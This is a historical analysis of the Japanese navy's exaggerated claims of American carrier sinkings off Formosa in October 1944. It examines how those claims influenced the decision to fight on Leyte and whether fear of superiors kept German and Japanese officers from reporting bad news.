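The Combined Fleet was badly placed to check the reports. At the end of September its staff had moved into an underground headquarters on a university campus near Yokohama, where they could learn no more about the battle than the Naval General Staff could in Tokyo. Its commander, Toyoda, was at Shinchiku in northern Formosa when the raids began, and his chief of staff sent out many of the orders. A command post at Kanoya, the base from which Kuno's own aircraft had flown, was given the job of assessing results. Kanoya was the best place to talk to the crews, but the officers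 there had heard the same stories and seen the same blackboard.

The review may also have been much shorter than seven hours. Bates lists a special victory message from Toyoda at 6.08 p.m. on the 14th, and a message at 8.35 p.m. in which his chief of staff claimed very heavy American carrier losses. If these times are in the same time zone as those on the Tokyo telegrams, Toyoda announced a victory twenty minutes after Kuno's figures came in, and his staff adopted large figures of its own within three hours. The 12.55 a.m. on the later telegram is when Tokyo received it, so coding and transmission probably took up some of the seven hours.

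Vice Admiral Takeo Kurita, who commanded the main battleship force near Singapore, received the Combined Fleet's figure of nine to thirteen carriers that night. He had no better information than Toyoda, but he did not believe the figure. He concluded that the Americans would invade the Philippines anyway and told his ships to be ready for battle by the following evening.

Staff officers could have tested the claims against the navy's own planning figures, as Yamada does. To sink one fleet carrier, the navy reckoned on four or five hits with 250-kilogram bombs and three or four torpedo hits, so seven to nine aircraft had to hit it. About 30 to 40 per cent of the weapons dropped could be expected to hit, so 20 to 26 aircraft had to reach the release point. Instructors taught the airmen that only about a tenth of them would get that far through the fighters and gunfire. Sinking one carrier would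 therefore take 200 to 260 sorties, and sinking ten would take at least 2,000. Japan could assemble about 600 aircraft in the area at most. Even if all 600 attacked together and every hit fell on a carrier, they would sink three.

The same planning figures make the claims for the first night alone even less plausible. Seventy-seven aircraft carried a torpedo or a bomb. If a tenth of them got through to drop their weapons, about eight would have scored about three hits, too few to sink one carrier. Sinking the six carriers in Kuno's lower estimate would have taken 42 hits, so more than half of all the weapons carried would have had to hit. The planning figures were rough, night attacks were meant to get more aircraft through, and torpedoes alone might have sunk a ship with fewer hits, but these allowances don't come near to explaining the difference between three hits and 42. The navy had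 already believed similar claims in November 1943, from the air battles off Bougainville, in the Solomon Islands.

Yamada thinks the high command preferred reports from the front to estimates of this kind, and found them persuasive partly because they were detailed. One crew reported flames coming from several places on a ship, and another said it had recognised a sinking battleship by her basket-shaped mast. These details made the reports seem carefully observed, and Tokyo had no way to check them.

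NIDS attributes the false total mainly to the lack of any system for checking unit reports objectively. It also cites the crews' poor training, the weather, rivalry between the army and the navy, and people's hopes for the battle. The army was no stricter than the navy about such reports. On 16 October a section of the Army General Staff recorded in its war diary that fifteen army aircraft had sunk six ships the day before, including three carriers, and called the result unprecedented.

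### How "damaged" became "sunk"

Almost every message from the front claimed sinkings, and very few claimed only damage. Yamada adds up the claims in the surviving telegrams from 12 to 16 October and gets 21 to 25 ships sunk, including 16 to 20 carriers, and only two damaged. He finds that the few reports of damage tended to disappear as staffs combined the messages. A ship first reported as damaged, type unknown, could appear in the summary as a sunken carrier or battleship. He compares this to rounding up a fraction and puts much of the blame on the Combined Fleet, which should have been reducing the claims.

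The two identical telegrams complicate this a little. The Combined Fleet did not inflate the claims in that case, because Kuno's message already listed the carriers as sunk. Any rounding up of the results for the 12th and 13th must have happened before his telegram left Kanoya, either within his own staff or in discussion with the Combined Fleet's officers at the base. Yamada says that the field units also rounded up results. In either case, staff officers who had not observed the attack turned a damaged ship of unknown type into a sunken carrier. This differs from a pilot's error of observation, such as mistaking a gun flash for a torpedo hit.

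Officers on the Naval General Staff then thought the total too high, so they changed "sunk" to "damaged" where the evidence for a sinking was vague. On 16 October the emperor received the revised figures of seventeen ships sunk and twenty-three damaged. The ships listed as sunk included ten carriers, four of which the staff described only as probably carriers, two battleships and three cruisers. Six more carriers were listed as damaged.

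Ten and six make sixteen, the number of carriers that naval intelligence believed the Americans had. The staff had evidently made the claims fit the number of ships available, and Yamada thinks it regarded the result as a safe, rather low estimate. The telegrams added together would have meant that the Japanese had sunk every carrier present and perhaps four more. The staff removed only what was impossible, so the version that passed as cautious still reported that the enemy's whole carrier force had sunk or was burning.

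Imperial General Headquarters announced the results to the public that same afternoon, at 3 and 4.30 p.m. The totals matched those given to the emperor, seventeen ships sunk and twenty-three damaged, but the number of carriers sunk was now eleven. With six more damaged, that made seventeen carriers hit, which was one more than the navy thought were there and, by coincidence, the true size of the American carrier force. Newspapers called the victory the greatest success since Pearl Harbor, and a song soon celebrated it.

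### Fukudome's one-third

Some evidence from before Fukudome published his article supports his statement that he believed only a third of Kuno's report. According to the WW2DB transcript, his former operations officer, Yamaguchi, told an American questioner in October 1945 that the published total was about thirty ships and that he put the real total at a third of that, about ten. Yamaguchi's questioners warned that he was so eager to help that he might be inventing answers, and many of his figures are wrong. Still, two officers from the same headquarters gave the same fraction seven years apart, which suggests that the staff customarily believed only a third of what was reported.

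Even after the discount, the claims were far from the truth. Yamaguchi's count of ten ships still included five carriers, heavily damaged or sunk. Fukudome explained that he had considered the T Attack Force the best unit in his fleet and was convinced that men with such training could achieve a third of what they claimed. The size of the discount therefore depended on his confidence in the force.

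Bates portrays a more credulous Fukudome. Fukudome had held his command for four months and was fighting his first battle with land-based aircraft, which he had never led before. Part of his staff was still at Kanoya, and the intelligence section on Formosa was not yet properly organised, so he had nobody competent to assess the pilots' reports. Bates concludes that Fukudome accepted the first night's claims and decided that the results were worth the losses. Bates infers this from Fukudome's situation and orders, since no report of his thinking at the time survives. The conclusion also concerns the 12th, two days before the telegram that Fukudome says he doubted. The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, because an admiral who believed only a third of the claims would still have thought that he had won. Fukudome does not say that he passed his doubts on to Toyoda or to Tokyo.

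### Claims, damage and losses

The table compares the main Japanese claims with the American damage and gives figures for Japanese aircraft. The daily damage figures come from Bates. The totals come from Yamada, except for Fukudome's count of aircraft.

| | Japanese figure at the time | Later records |
|---|---|---|
| Attack of 12 October | 6–8 carriers sunk | No ship damaged |
| Attack of 13 October | 3–5 carriers sunk | Cruiser Canberra crippled, carrier Franklin slightly damaged |
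| Last attack of 14 October | 3 carriers, 1 battleship and 1 heavy cruiser sunk; others probably sunk | Cruiser Houston crippled |
| All ships sunk, as announced on 16 October | 17 | 0 |
| All ships damaged, as announced on 16 October | 23 | 6 |
| Japanese aircraft lost | 74 (to the emperor, 16 October); 312 (to the public, 19 October) | At least 174; about 330 by Fukudome's count |

Other sources give different totals. Fukudome recalled an announcement of twelve ships sunk, all cruisers or larger, and twenty-three others hit. The communiqué of 16 October also gave twenty-three ships hit, but it listed sixteen of cruiser size or larger as sunk. Fukudome was writing eight years later and probably misremembered. NIDS gives the overall result that Imperial General Headquarters announced for the battle as forty-five ships sunk or damaged, including eleven carriers sunk and eight badly damaged.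 This total must have come after the forty ships of 16 October, because it includes two more damaged carriers.

Counts of American losses vary for a simpler reason, which is that some include every damaged ship and others only the seriously damaged ones. No ships were sunk, and six were damaged (two carriers, three cruisers and a destroyer). Only the cruisers Canberra and Houston were seriously damaged, and these are the two that Fukudome and NIDS count. The choice affects how wrong the claims look. Two ships are 5 per cent of the forty announced on 16 October, which fits Fukudome's "less than one-tenth", while six are 15 per cent.

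Japanese aircraft losses are harder to establish than American ship losses. Besides the 179 aircraft lost in attacks on the fleet, Fukudome counted about 150 lost over Formosa or on the ground there. The 179 is close to Yamada's minimum of 174, and the combined total is close to the 312 that Tokyo published on 19 October. Yamaguchi first told his American questioner that the navy had lost 90 aircraft and later accepted that the total for both services might have reached 500. The Americans thought his first figures were far too low.

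### Invention or error

Yamada concludes that the navy did not make up the Formosa result to deceive the emperor, even though a government at war has an obvious motive to invent a victory and Japan's wartime communiqués deserve their bad reputation. He thinks the high command deceived itself, through false reports from the front and its own hopes.

His best evidence is that the emperor and the public heard nearly the same account of American losses off Formosa, differing by a single carrier. If the naval staff had known the truth and lied to the public for the sake of morale, it would presumably have given the emperor, its supreme commander, a different figure in private. It did this with its own losses a few days later. The navy lost 28 warships in the battles around Leyte at the end of October. The emperor received reports of 20 sunk and six more missing or left behind, most of them by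 name, while the public heard of six.

Equal figures would also fit a navy that was lying to both the emperor and the public, so this comparison alone cannot show whether the navy believed its own figures. Other evidence suggests that it did. The report of 13 October left unclear what kinds of ships had been hit and whether one of the Japanese attacks had taken place, details that someone inventing a victory would have supplied. The report of 16 October included new sightings of American carriers, which undercut the victory it announced. The Army General Staff's war diary, which was not written for publication, repeated Kuno's figures on the 15th and called them the best news since the fighting on Guadalcanal two years earlier. Toyoda was also sending cruisers and destroyers to finish off a supposedly beaten enemy, and he would hardly have risked them for a story he knew to be false.

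Neither explanation fully fits the figures for Japanese aircraft losses. On 16 October the emperor was told that 74 aircraft had failed to return. The real number was at least 174, and three days later newspapers reported 312. Yamada finds no sign that the emperor ever received a corrected total, because by then the reports were about Leyte. The public was better informed about these losses than the emperor, which suggests disorder more than a plan to mislead him.

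All this evidence concerns what officers in Tokyo believed. It is much weaker evidence of what people believed at Kanoya, where the large numbers began. Some airmen may have claimed hits they knew they had not made, and the telegrams cannot show how many did. A staff officer who counted a damaged ship as sunk was also not quite sincere, even if he expected the ship to sink.

Sincere error also explains the announcement better than it explains what followed. Contrary evidence reached Tokyo from 16 October onwards, and the Naval General Staff kept reporting newly found enemy carriers to the emperor. But Yamada finds no surviving report in which it substantially corrected an earlier claim. On 21 October the emperor issued a formal message praising the commanders for destroying much of the enemy fleet. After that, in Yamada's judgement, neither the emperor nor the high command could easily retract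 the claim.

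## How the false victory affected the decision to fight on Leyte

On 16 October, the day Tokyo announced the victory, Japanese search aircraft found thirteen American carriers south-east of Formosa. Bates, in the second volume of his study (1955), writes that they were in three groups, one with seven carriers. The figures the Naval General Staff gave the emperor that day implied that at most six American carriers were still afloat.

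The high command still went ahead with a decisive battle at Leyte, and the army gave up its plan to make its main stand on Luzon. The usual explanation is that the army believed the victory was real because the navy withheld the truth. The surviving diaries and telegrams only partly support this.

### What the searches found

The sightings were evidence independent of the crews who had claimed the sinkings, which the Combined Fleet had lacked when it endorsed Kuno's figures. Flying boats made two more contacts before 3 a.m. on 17 October. About a hundred aircraft bombed Manila at eight, and by about ten the navy had located four carrier groups, three off Formosa and northern Luzon and one off Manila.

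Some sightings seemed to support the claims. Yamada quotes a report to the emperor, apparently from about 15 October, describing a carrier and two battleships almost stopped and trailing oil, guarded by eleven destroyers, with other damaged ships probably in the area. On the 17th a search aircraft reported three carriers and three battleships moving at about ten knots, with one ship under tow. The Americans were towing away the damaged cruisers Canberra and Houston, which probably explains both sightings. A staff officer who believed in the victory could take signs of damage to a few ships as evidence that the other claims were also true.

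At 9.46 that morning the Combined Fleet's chief of staff sent his view of the situation to Fukudome's headquarters and to Toyoda's party on Formosa. He expected the enemy to land in the central and southern Philippines despite "the severe losses inflicted on his carrier task forces". Bates finds the reference to severe losses surprising, because the sender and the recipients all knew about the thirteen carriers and the four groups. He concludes that the chief of staff was trying to keep up the fiction that Tokyo had announced the day before.

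That is a guess about his motive, and it would be odd to keep up a fiction in a secret message to people who knew better. The chief of staff may have believed that the Americans had lost some carriers but still had many. About forty minutes earlier, he had told the commander of Japan's carriers to be ready to lure the American task force north, away from the landing area. Although the navy's August plan had already given the Japanese carriers this task, he would hardly have needed a decoy if he thought most of the American carriers were sunk or burning.

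Captain Mitsuo Fuchida, the Combined Fleet's air staff officer, later said that the staff had believed very little of the claims. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Interrogation Nav No. 29* (1945) quotes him as saying, "We thought we sank one aircraft carrier, and inflicted minor damage on two." This was close to the truth, but he did not say when the staff reached this estimate. He was also inconsistent about the loss of 500 aircraft in the October raids, saying first that it had not affected the plans for the Philippines and later that it had doomed them, although the questioner suspected a translation problem.

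The Naval General Staff's intelligence records for 17 October list four carrier groups with "more than eight carriers". Bates cannot explain why the figure was lower than the thirteen seen the day before. The staff may have assumed at least two carriers for each group, since the flying boats had found two of the groups in the dark and nobody had counted their ships.

Not everyone at the Combined Fleet's headquarters shared these doubts. *陸軍による海戦情報入手とその後の意志決定* ("The Army's Receipt of Naval Battle Information and Its Later Decisions"; Inoue, 2010) quotes the diary of Hidemaru Ichikizaki, an officer attached to that headquarters. On 26 October Ichikizaki wondered how many American carrier groups there could be and wrote that he could not understand it, given the results off Formosa. Nobody seems to have told him that those results were in doubt, though ten days had passed since the first sightings.

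Toyoda had received the search reports on Formosa, but on 21 October, in reply to the emperor's message of praise, he told his forces that the opening battle was going well. Yamada thinks such statements encouraged the hope that one more push would stop the American advance.

### From Luzon to Leyte

In the summer of 1944, Imperial General Headquarters prepared four plans called Shō ("victory"), each for a different part of the line from the Philippines to the Kuril Islands. Shō-1 covered the Philippines. In his U.S. Naval Institute article, Fukudome explained that the plans relied mainly on land-based aircraft because the navy had lost nearly all its carrier aircraft in the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June.

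*The Japanese Reaction*, a chapter of a US Army history of the Leyte campaign, describes a dispute among Japanese army leaders about where to fight on land. Imperial General Headquarters wanted the decisive battle on Luzon, the main northern island, with only delaying actions elsewhere. The 14th Area Army, which General Yamashita commanded in the Philippines, agreed. But the command above it, the Southern Army under Field Marshal Terauchi, argued that the army should fight the decisive battle wherever the enemy landed, because nobody could hold Luzon if the Americans took the central islands and built airfields there.

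According to *The Japanese Reaction*, the news from Formosa ended the argument among the commands, which now agreed that the American fleet was badly weakened and that this was the time to finish it off. NIDS also writes that the high command believed the claims and hurriedly moved the planned battle from Luzon to Leyte.

Neither work explains why a naval victory should have settled a dispute about where to fight on land, but the reason was probably transport. To fight a major battle on Leyte, the army had to bring in troops by sea and keep them supplied. This was extremely dangerous with seventeen American carriers nearby, but if most of them had been sunk, the Southern Army's plan looked much more practical.

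The navy committed itself first. At 2.05 p.m. on 16 October, the day of the sightings, the Combined Fleet told Kurita's battleship force to prepare to sail. The next morning American troops landed on Suluan, a small island at the entrance to Leyte Gulf. The Combined Fleet issued the alert for Shō-1 at 8.35 and ordered Kurita to Brunei, on Borneo, at 9.28. Toyoda activated the plan on the 18th, two days before the main landing on Leyte. He had intended to fight on the 22nd, but supply and fuel problems delayed the battle until the 25th.

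The army's decision is harder to date. Inoue says that on 27 October the army's leaders ordered the change to a decisive land battle on Leyte, which brought the 14th Area Army into the battle. But the commander of the 4th Air Army, the army's air force in the Philippines, had decided on the 21st to use his whole force against the landing. *The Japanese Reaction* also describes aircraft protecting convoys to Leyte from the 25th. The army was therefore already committing itself to Leyte before the telegrams of 27 October, so they can explain only why it continued.

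The air battle off Formosa had already used up much of the strength that Shō-1 required. Bates estimates that the T Attack Force lost about three-quarters of its serviceable aircraft and the rest of Fukudome's air fleet lost about a third. About 505 aircraft remained, and they urgently needed reorganising. Toyoda had also sent aircraft from the carriers' air groups into the battle, so his carriers could do little at Leyte except serve as decoys. All four sank there, along with three battleships, ten cruisers and nine destroyers.

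The Japanese army kept sending troops to Ormoc, a port on Leyte's west coast. The Americans at first had too few aircraft to stop them, and large numbers got through. Each unit sent to Leyte left one fewer to defend Luzon. The 4th Air Army had to use most of its fighters to protect the convoys instead of attacking the landing, and its losses were heavy. Fuchida told his American questioner that after Leyte the navy sent hardly any aircraft to Luzon, because it "had no power".

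### Did the navy mislead the army?

Many former army officers blamed the navy for the decision to fight on Leyte. Inoue quotes Shinobu Takayama, who wrote that the navy had led the army into disaster in the Philippines by telling it that the enemy's carriers had been annihilated. Kyōji Tominaga, who had commanded the 4th Air Army, said that the navy told nothing but lies. The historian Minoru Nomura claimed more broadly that the two services received none of each other's information.

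Inoue became suspicious because the men who had directed the army's operations did not mention this complaint in their recollections. He compared the diary of Jōichirō Sanada, head of operations on the Army General Staff, with the notes of his naval counterpart, Tasuku Nakazawa.

Nakazawa's notes for 26 October put the surviving American force at three fleet carriers, three light carriers, at least ten escort carriers (smaller and slower ships) and about ten battleships. Sanada's diary has almost the same figures and describes the fleet and light carriers as nearly undamaged. Inoue writes that the navy gave the army these figures on the 27th, but his note cites the diary entry for the 26th. The navy had therefore given the army its own estimate with little change. It also gave the army a list of American losses at Leyte Gulf that was much shorter than the publicly announced list.

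At 10.25 p.m. on 27 October Takushirō Hattori, who headed the operations section under Sanada, sent a telegram to the field. He wrote that the American carrier force had undoubtedly suffered an almost annihilating blow and that the situation broadly favoured Japan. He said it was time to concentrate all strength at the decisive point. He did not mention the surviving carriers. Inoue concludes that the army's leaders kept the navy's information from the men who had to fight the battle, and that these men then blamed the navy.

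The telegram was seriously misleading, but Hattori may have believed much of it. If six of the original sixteen fleet and light carriers were intact, ten must have been sunk or damaged. "Almost annihilating" exaggerates this, but the officers around him were also hopeful. Sanada's diary for the 27th includes remarks that the battle had gone well overall and that one more effort was needed. They were optimistic even though the navy had by then told the army about Japanese carrier losses.

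The navy's count was also far too low. The Americans had lost only one light carrier from the task force, leaving sixteen fleet and light carriers. The navy thought that only six were nearly undamaged, because it had overclaimed at Leyte Gulf as well. Its list for that battle includes seven fleet or light carriers sunk or damaged, one of them identified only as a probable carrier. Adding the six nearly undamaged carriers gives thirteen, the number the searchers had seen on 16 October. This may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if the naval staff had dropped the Formosa claims and was counting from the sightings.

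The diaries Inoue cites therefore show that the navy did not hide the enemy's remaining strength from the army at the end of October, but not what it told the army between 16 and 22 October, when Shō-1 began and the Americans landed. Inoue also says in his conclusion that the navy gave the army a count of the surviving carriers after the Formosa battle, but he cites no document for this. His evidence that the navy promptly reported its own losses makes the claim more believable, though reporting a loss is different from retracting a victory the emperor had already heard about.

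The table sets out what each headquarters knew about the American carriers and what it said about them.

| Headquarters | Evidence that carriers had survived | What it said about the battle |
|---|---|---|
| Fukudome's air fleet | 16–17 October: the search reports | Fukudome wrote in 1952 that he had believed a third of Kuno's report |
| Combined Fleet | 16–17 October: the search reports | 17 October: severe American losses; 21 October: a favourable opening battle |
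| Naval General Staff | 16 October: new sightings; 17 October: more than eight carriers | 16 October: ten carriers sunk and six damaged |
| Army General Staff | 26 or 27 October: six nearly undamaged, plus about ten escort carriers | 27 October: carrier force almost annihilated |
| Commands in the Philippines | 17 October: air raids on Manila | Army commanders received the optimistic telegram of 27 October |

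These are the earliest dates for which Bates, Yamada and Inoue give evidence, so the army staff may have known sooner. The Philippine commands could tell from the raids that some carriers had survived, but they could not tell how many from a raid by a hundred aircraft.

### Hori's warning

The army would bear more of the blame if the account of Major Hori, one of its intelligence officers, is true. He wrote that he had warned Tokyo about the claims after questioning airmen at Kanoya on 13 October, three days before the navy's searchers found the thirteen carriers. He maintained that someone at Imperial General Headquarters had suppressed the warning.

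The suppression of Hori's warning is much less certain than his account of the scene at Kanoya. Hori was in Kyushu when the warning should have reached Tokyo, so he must have inferred what happened to it there or heard about it later. The claim rests on his word, not on a record from the office that supposedly received the warning. Inoue, who was looking for reports from the navy, used Sanada's diary for that month but cites no entry about Hori. A missing record would not disprove the story, because an officer who wanted to suppress a warning had little reason to file it.

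On 15 October, the officer writing the Army General Staff's war diary repeated Kuno's figures with delight, apparently unaffected by Hori's warning. He may never have seen the warning, or he may have read it and preferred the Combined Fleet's endorsement, which had arrived early that morning. Hori could report that nobody had confirmed the sinkings, but he could not tell from Kanoya how many American carriers were still afloat. When the army received a count of the surviving carriers two weeks later, the operations section left it out of its telegram.

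### How much difference the false report made

The navy would almost certainly have fought at Leyte even without the false victory. Toyoda said after the war that losing the Philippines would have cut the sea route to the south, leaving ships in Japan without fuel and ships in the south without ammunition. He therefore saw no sense in saving the fleet and losing the islands. Fuchida gave a similar reason and said that the navy went ahead "knowing that the action was unreasonable". Both officers were explaining a defeat, which may have influenced their accounts, but the navy's plan to use its carriers as bait also suggests that its staff expected a strong enemy.

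*Battle Experience*, a US Navy account of the battle, says exaggerated claims "probably" made the Japanese bolder. This plausibly describes their mood, but the reasons Toyoda and Fuchida gave for fighting did not depend on American losses off Formosa.

The false report probably mattered much more to the army. The Southern Army had argued all summer for fighting wherever the Americans landed, but had not persuaded Tokyo. Tokyo changed its mind soon after the announcement, and the news removed what was probably the strongest practical objection. But by then the Americans had also landed on Leyte, and the Japanese fleet and air forces were committed to fighting there. Some army leaders might have wanted to join them even with an accurate count of the carriers. The false victory seems most likely to have won over officers who had preferred to fight on Luzon and given the Southern Army a better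 argument for a decision it already wanted.

The false victory cannot fully explain why the army kept fighting on Leyte. By 27 October the operations staff knew that at least six fleet and light carriers were nearly undamaged, which should have made them reconsider sending convoys to the island. But the Japanese had also misjudged the fighting in Leyte Gulf. *The Japanese Reaction* says they thought it had ended about even, and so they kept sending troops.

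## Did fear keep officers from reporting bad news?

Fear cannot explain much of what the airmen got wrong off Formosa, because most of them seem to have thought they were reporting good news. Fear can explain a silence or a false statement only when the officer knew the truth would be unwelcome. Hitler's generals often knew this in 1941 and 1942, and Japanese naval officers knew it whenever they had to report the loss of their own ships.

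### Hitler and the generals who contradicted him

Every general who advised Hitler about Stalingrad knew that several senior commanders had lost their posts the winter before. In December 1941 a Soviet counter-attack drove the Germans back from Moscow, and Hitler ordered his armies to hold their positions. He removed Walther von Brauchitsch, the army's commander-in-chief, and took the post himself. Heinz Guderian, who commanded a tank army, flew to Hitler's headquarters to argue for a withdrawal and lost his command a few days later. In January Hitler expelled another tank commander, Erich Hoepner, from the army for pulling back without permission. A court martial sentenced Hans von Sponeck, who had retreated in the Crimea, to death, which Hitler changed to imprisonment.

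More dismissals followed in September 1942, when the German offensive in the Caucasus slowed. Hitler blamed Wilhelm List, the field marshal in command there, and sent Jodl to see him. Jodl came back and said that List had only followed Hitler's own orders. Hitler was so furious that he stopped eating with his staff, refused to shake Jodl's hand and brought in stenographers to record the daily briefings. He removed List from command and talked of replacing Jodl with Paulus once Stalingrad had fallen. On 24 September he dismissed Franz Halder, Zeitzler's predecessor as chief of the Army General Staff.

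Jodl kept his post and became more careful. His deputy, Walter Warlimont, recalled after the war that Jodl had concluded from the quarrel that nobody should point out a dictator's mistakes to him, because a dictator needs his self-confidence. This fits the hedged advice Jodl gave about the airlift two months later. He may have been afraid for his position, but Warlimont's account suggests that he had also convinced himself that silence was good for Hitler.

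Most of these men lost their posts for retreating or for disputing an order. Halder wrote in 1949 that Hitler had rushed with clenched fists at an officer who was reading out figures on Soviet reserves and tank production. This is the closest case to a punishment for reporting a number, but Halder may have exaggerated it, since he had his own dismissal to explain and wanted to distance the General Staff from Hitler. Reporting a bad figure was also little safer for a general than disputing an order, because a commander who reports that he cannot hold a position is usually asking to leave it.

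The penalties were also uneven. Hitler removed Gerd von Rundstedt from command of his army group in December 1941, then gave him the command in western Europe the following March. A senior general who annoyed Hitler risked his career, but rarely his freedom or his life.

### Udet and Jeschonnek

The Luftwaffe dismissed fewer of its senior men, but two of them killed themselves. Ernst Udet, a famous fighter pilot of the First World War, was in charge of developing and procuring aircraft, a job he was not capable of doing. New aircraft arrived late or did not work, production fell behind, and during 1941 Milch took over much of Udet's authority. Udet shot himself on 17 November 1941, leaving messages that accused Göring of abandoning him. The government announced that he had died while testing a new weapon.

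Jeschonnek shot himself on 18 August 1943, after American bombers struck deep inside Germany by day and British bombers hit the rocket research station at Peenemünde by night. Hitler had been taking his complaints about the Luftwaffe to Jeschonnek, and Göring held Jeschonnek responsible. Jeschonnek wrote in a note that he could no longer work with Göring, and ended it with a salute to Hitler. The official cause of death was illness.

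The deaths of Udet and Jeschonnek show how Göring's subordinates could be blamed for failures that were partly his. Jeschonnek knew about Udet's death when he made his own estimate for Stalingrad a year later. But Jeschonnek's suicide came nine months after the airlift decision and followed a long run of defeats, so it is weak evidence of his state of mind in November 1942. Fear may explain why he obeyed that month when Göring forbade him to tell Hitler about the supply containers, and why he tried to withdraw his estimate so mildly. It does not explain the estimate itself, which he gave before anyone had shown him that it was wrong. The salute to Hitler in his last note suggests that admiration shaped his manner as much as fear did.

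If his friend Lörzer remembered correctly, Göring said that he himself had been under pressure and had agreed to the airlift to avoid being blamed for refusing it.

### Officers who spoke plainly

Richthofen, Weichs and Zeitzler openly opposed the airlift, so the dismissals had not frightened everyone into silence. None of the three suffered for it. Hitler made Richthofen and Weichs field marshals in February 1943, the month the last German troops in Stalingrad surrendered. Zeitzler stayed in his post until the summer of 1944. Paulus told Hitler on 23 November 1942 that timely and adequate supply was out of the question, and Hitler promoted him a week later.

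This does not prove that every officer could speak safely. Richthofen was Hitler's favourite airman, and Hitler himself had picked Zeitzler only two months before. Men who felt secure were more likely to object, and Hitler was more likely to forgive them. Fiebig and Pickert, who had less standing, warned the Sixth Army rather than Hitler, though that was also their proper channel.

Fear was probably most harmful among the men who saw Hitler every day. Neither Jodl nor Keitel gave Zeitzler the support he needed in the room, so Hitler could treat the warnings from the front as the pessimism of one new chief of staff. The warnings had reached Hitler, but the advisers who could have made them harder to dismiss kept quiet or agreed with him.

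### Four carriers lost at Midway

The Japanese navy's reports of its own losses are a clearer test than most of the German evidence, because the true losses are known and several diaries show who learned of them and when. At the Battle of Midway, on 5 and 6 June 1942 by Japanese time, the navy lost four of its best carriers, Akagi, Kaga, Sōryū and Hiryū. An admiral who feared admitting failure would have found this news very hard to report, especially to the army, the navy's rival.

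Radio reports from the fleet reached the Naval General Staff almost as the ships were lost, as Inoue shows from the diary of Prince Takamatsu, the emperor's brother, who was serving on the staff. On 6 June the navy's operations section asked its army counterparts to come over. Kumao Imoto, one of the army officers who went, wrote that the naval officers looked grim and that the visitors heard all four carriers had sunk and nearly all the experienced airmen had died. The report about the airmen overstated the losses, since most of them had survived.

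The next day the Naval General Staff formally notified the army's leaders. It named the four ships, listed the carriers that were left, and described the general situation as a catastrophe. On 11 June it explained that with two remaining carriers, apparently meaning the large ones, the navy could only stand on the defensive. Shin'ichi Tanaka, the army's head of operations, wrote in his diary that Japan's mastery of the Pacific had collapsed. The two staffs also agreed to send the army detachment to Guam instead of landing it on Midway.

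Most other army officers learned much less. According to Imoto, the only people in the army allowed to know were the operations section and a handful of the highest officials in the General Staff and the War Ministry. Kenryō Satō, who was among them, recalled that the vice-chief of staff told him about the loss of the four carriers and asked him not to repeat it, for the sake of morale. General Shunroku Hata was not among them, although he had been army minister and now commanded the Japanese forces in China. He heard about Midway on 8 July, more than a month after the battle, and wrote in his diary that Japan had lost two carriers.

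Imperial General Headquarters had also given the public the figure of two. Inoue found a naval document explaining the figure. If a ship was disabled after escaping the enemy, the navy was not to publish its loss until doing so could no longer harm operations. Kaga and Sōryū had sunk on the day of the attack, and the navy assumed that the Americans knew about them. It hoped that they did not know about Akagi and Hiryū. The rule was meant to deceive the Americans, and a courier could still have taken Hata the truth. The army leaders preferred to give a senior commander the public version, either for security or to protect morale.

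Because their own superiors had told them nothing, officers outside the small circle wrongly assumed that the navy had told the army nothing. Inoue thinks this is how the story of the secretive navy spread after the war.

### Four carriers lost at Leyte Gulf

The navy handled the next loss of four carriers differently. On 25 October 1944 American aircraft and cruisers sank Zuikaku, Zuihō, Chitose and Chiyoda, the carriers of Vice Admiral Jisaburō Ozawa's decoy force. Ozawa knew this the same day. So did the captain of the battleship Hyūga, who wrote in his diary that the four carriers were gone. But other officers following the radio traffic recorded only that enemy aircraft had found Ozawa in the morning and that he had later moved his command to the cruiser Ōyodo and was still fighting.

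The Combined Fleet knew that the four carriers were lost by the 26th at the latest, and perhaps on the 25th. Toyoda's diary lists the losses under the 25th, although he may have filled in the entry later. Ichikizaki, an officer attached to Toyoda's headquarters, wrote about them on the 26th. Yet according to the official Japanese war history, the Naval General Staff heard only after Ozawa's ships had reached the island of Amami Ōshima at noon on the 27th. Inoue concludes that the Combined Fleet held the news back from its superiors for more than a day.

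| Battle | Who learned of the losses | When | Carriers lost, as they heard it |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Midway, 5–6 June 1942 | Army operations section | 6 June | 4 |
| | Army leaders, formally | 7 June | 4 |
| | Hata, commander in China | 8 July | 2 |
| Leyte Gulf, 25 October 1944 | Combined Fleet | By 26 October | 4 |
| | Naval General Staff | Afternoon of 27 October | 4 |
| | Army General Staff | 27 October | 4 |
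| | Emperor | Morning of 28 October | 4 |

The Combined Fleet's other reports make reluctance a less likely explanation for the delay than it first appears. Musashi, one of the two largest battleships in the world, sank on the evening of 24 October, and the emperor heard of the loss at nine the next morning. The same report covered the battleships Yamashiro and Fusō, which had sunk before dawn that day. A headquarters ashamed of its losses would have had at least as much reason to hide the loss of Musashi as the loss of four carriers it had sent out as bait with few aircraft on board.

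Toyoda's staff may instead have been waiting for Ozawa to confirm the losses in person. Inoue cites no document that gives a reason. Part of his evidence is also weaker than it looks, because Ichikizaki's diary survives as extracts with Ichikizaki's later commentary. Tokyo had some of the bad news by the morning of the 26th, when the Naval General Staff reported to the emperor that Zuikaku could no longer communicate, that Ozawa had left the ship and that Chitose had fallen behind. When the Naval General Staff learned that all four carriers had sunk, it told the army the same day.

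### What the emperor heard about losses

Japanese officers had the most reason to be embarrassed when they reported to the emperor. His closest adviser, Kōichi Kido, recalled after the war that the high command had told him even the worst news without hiding or delaying it. Yamada largely agrees about the ships. By his count, the reports of 23 to 28 October mentioned 26 of the 28 warships lost around Leyte, leaving out only the destroyers Hatsuzuki and Hayashimo. He criticises the late report on the carriers but thinks the rest were fairly accurate for news received during a battle.

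The naval staff also corrected these reports. It listed the destroyer Shigure as sunk, then a day later as on her way home. It changed the cruiser Mogami's status from burning to sunk. The staff never corrected its claims of American losses in this way, although the evidence against them was at least as good. When a Japanese ship went missing, her own command soon knew whether she had come back.

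Inoue disputes the count. According to a similar table in an earlier book by Yamada, the emperor learned on 23 October that the heavy cruisers Atago and Maya had sunk, but Inoue found that the report for that day does not mention them. The 2006 article repeats the entry. If Inoue is right, the emperor's reports omitted four of the 28 ships, including two major warships.

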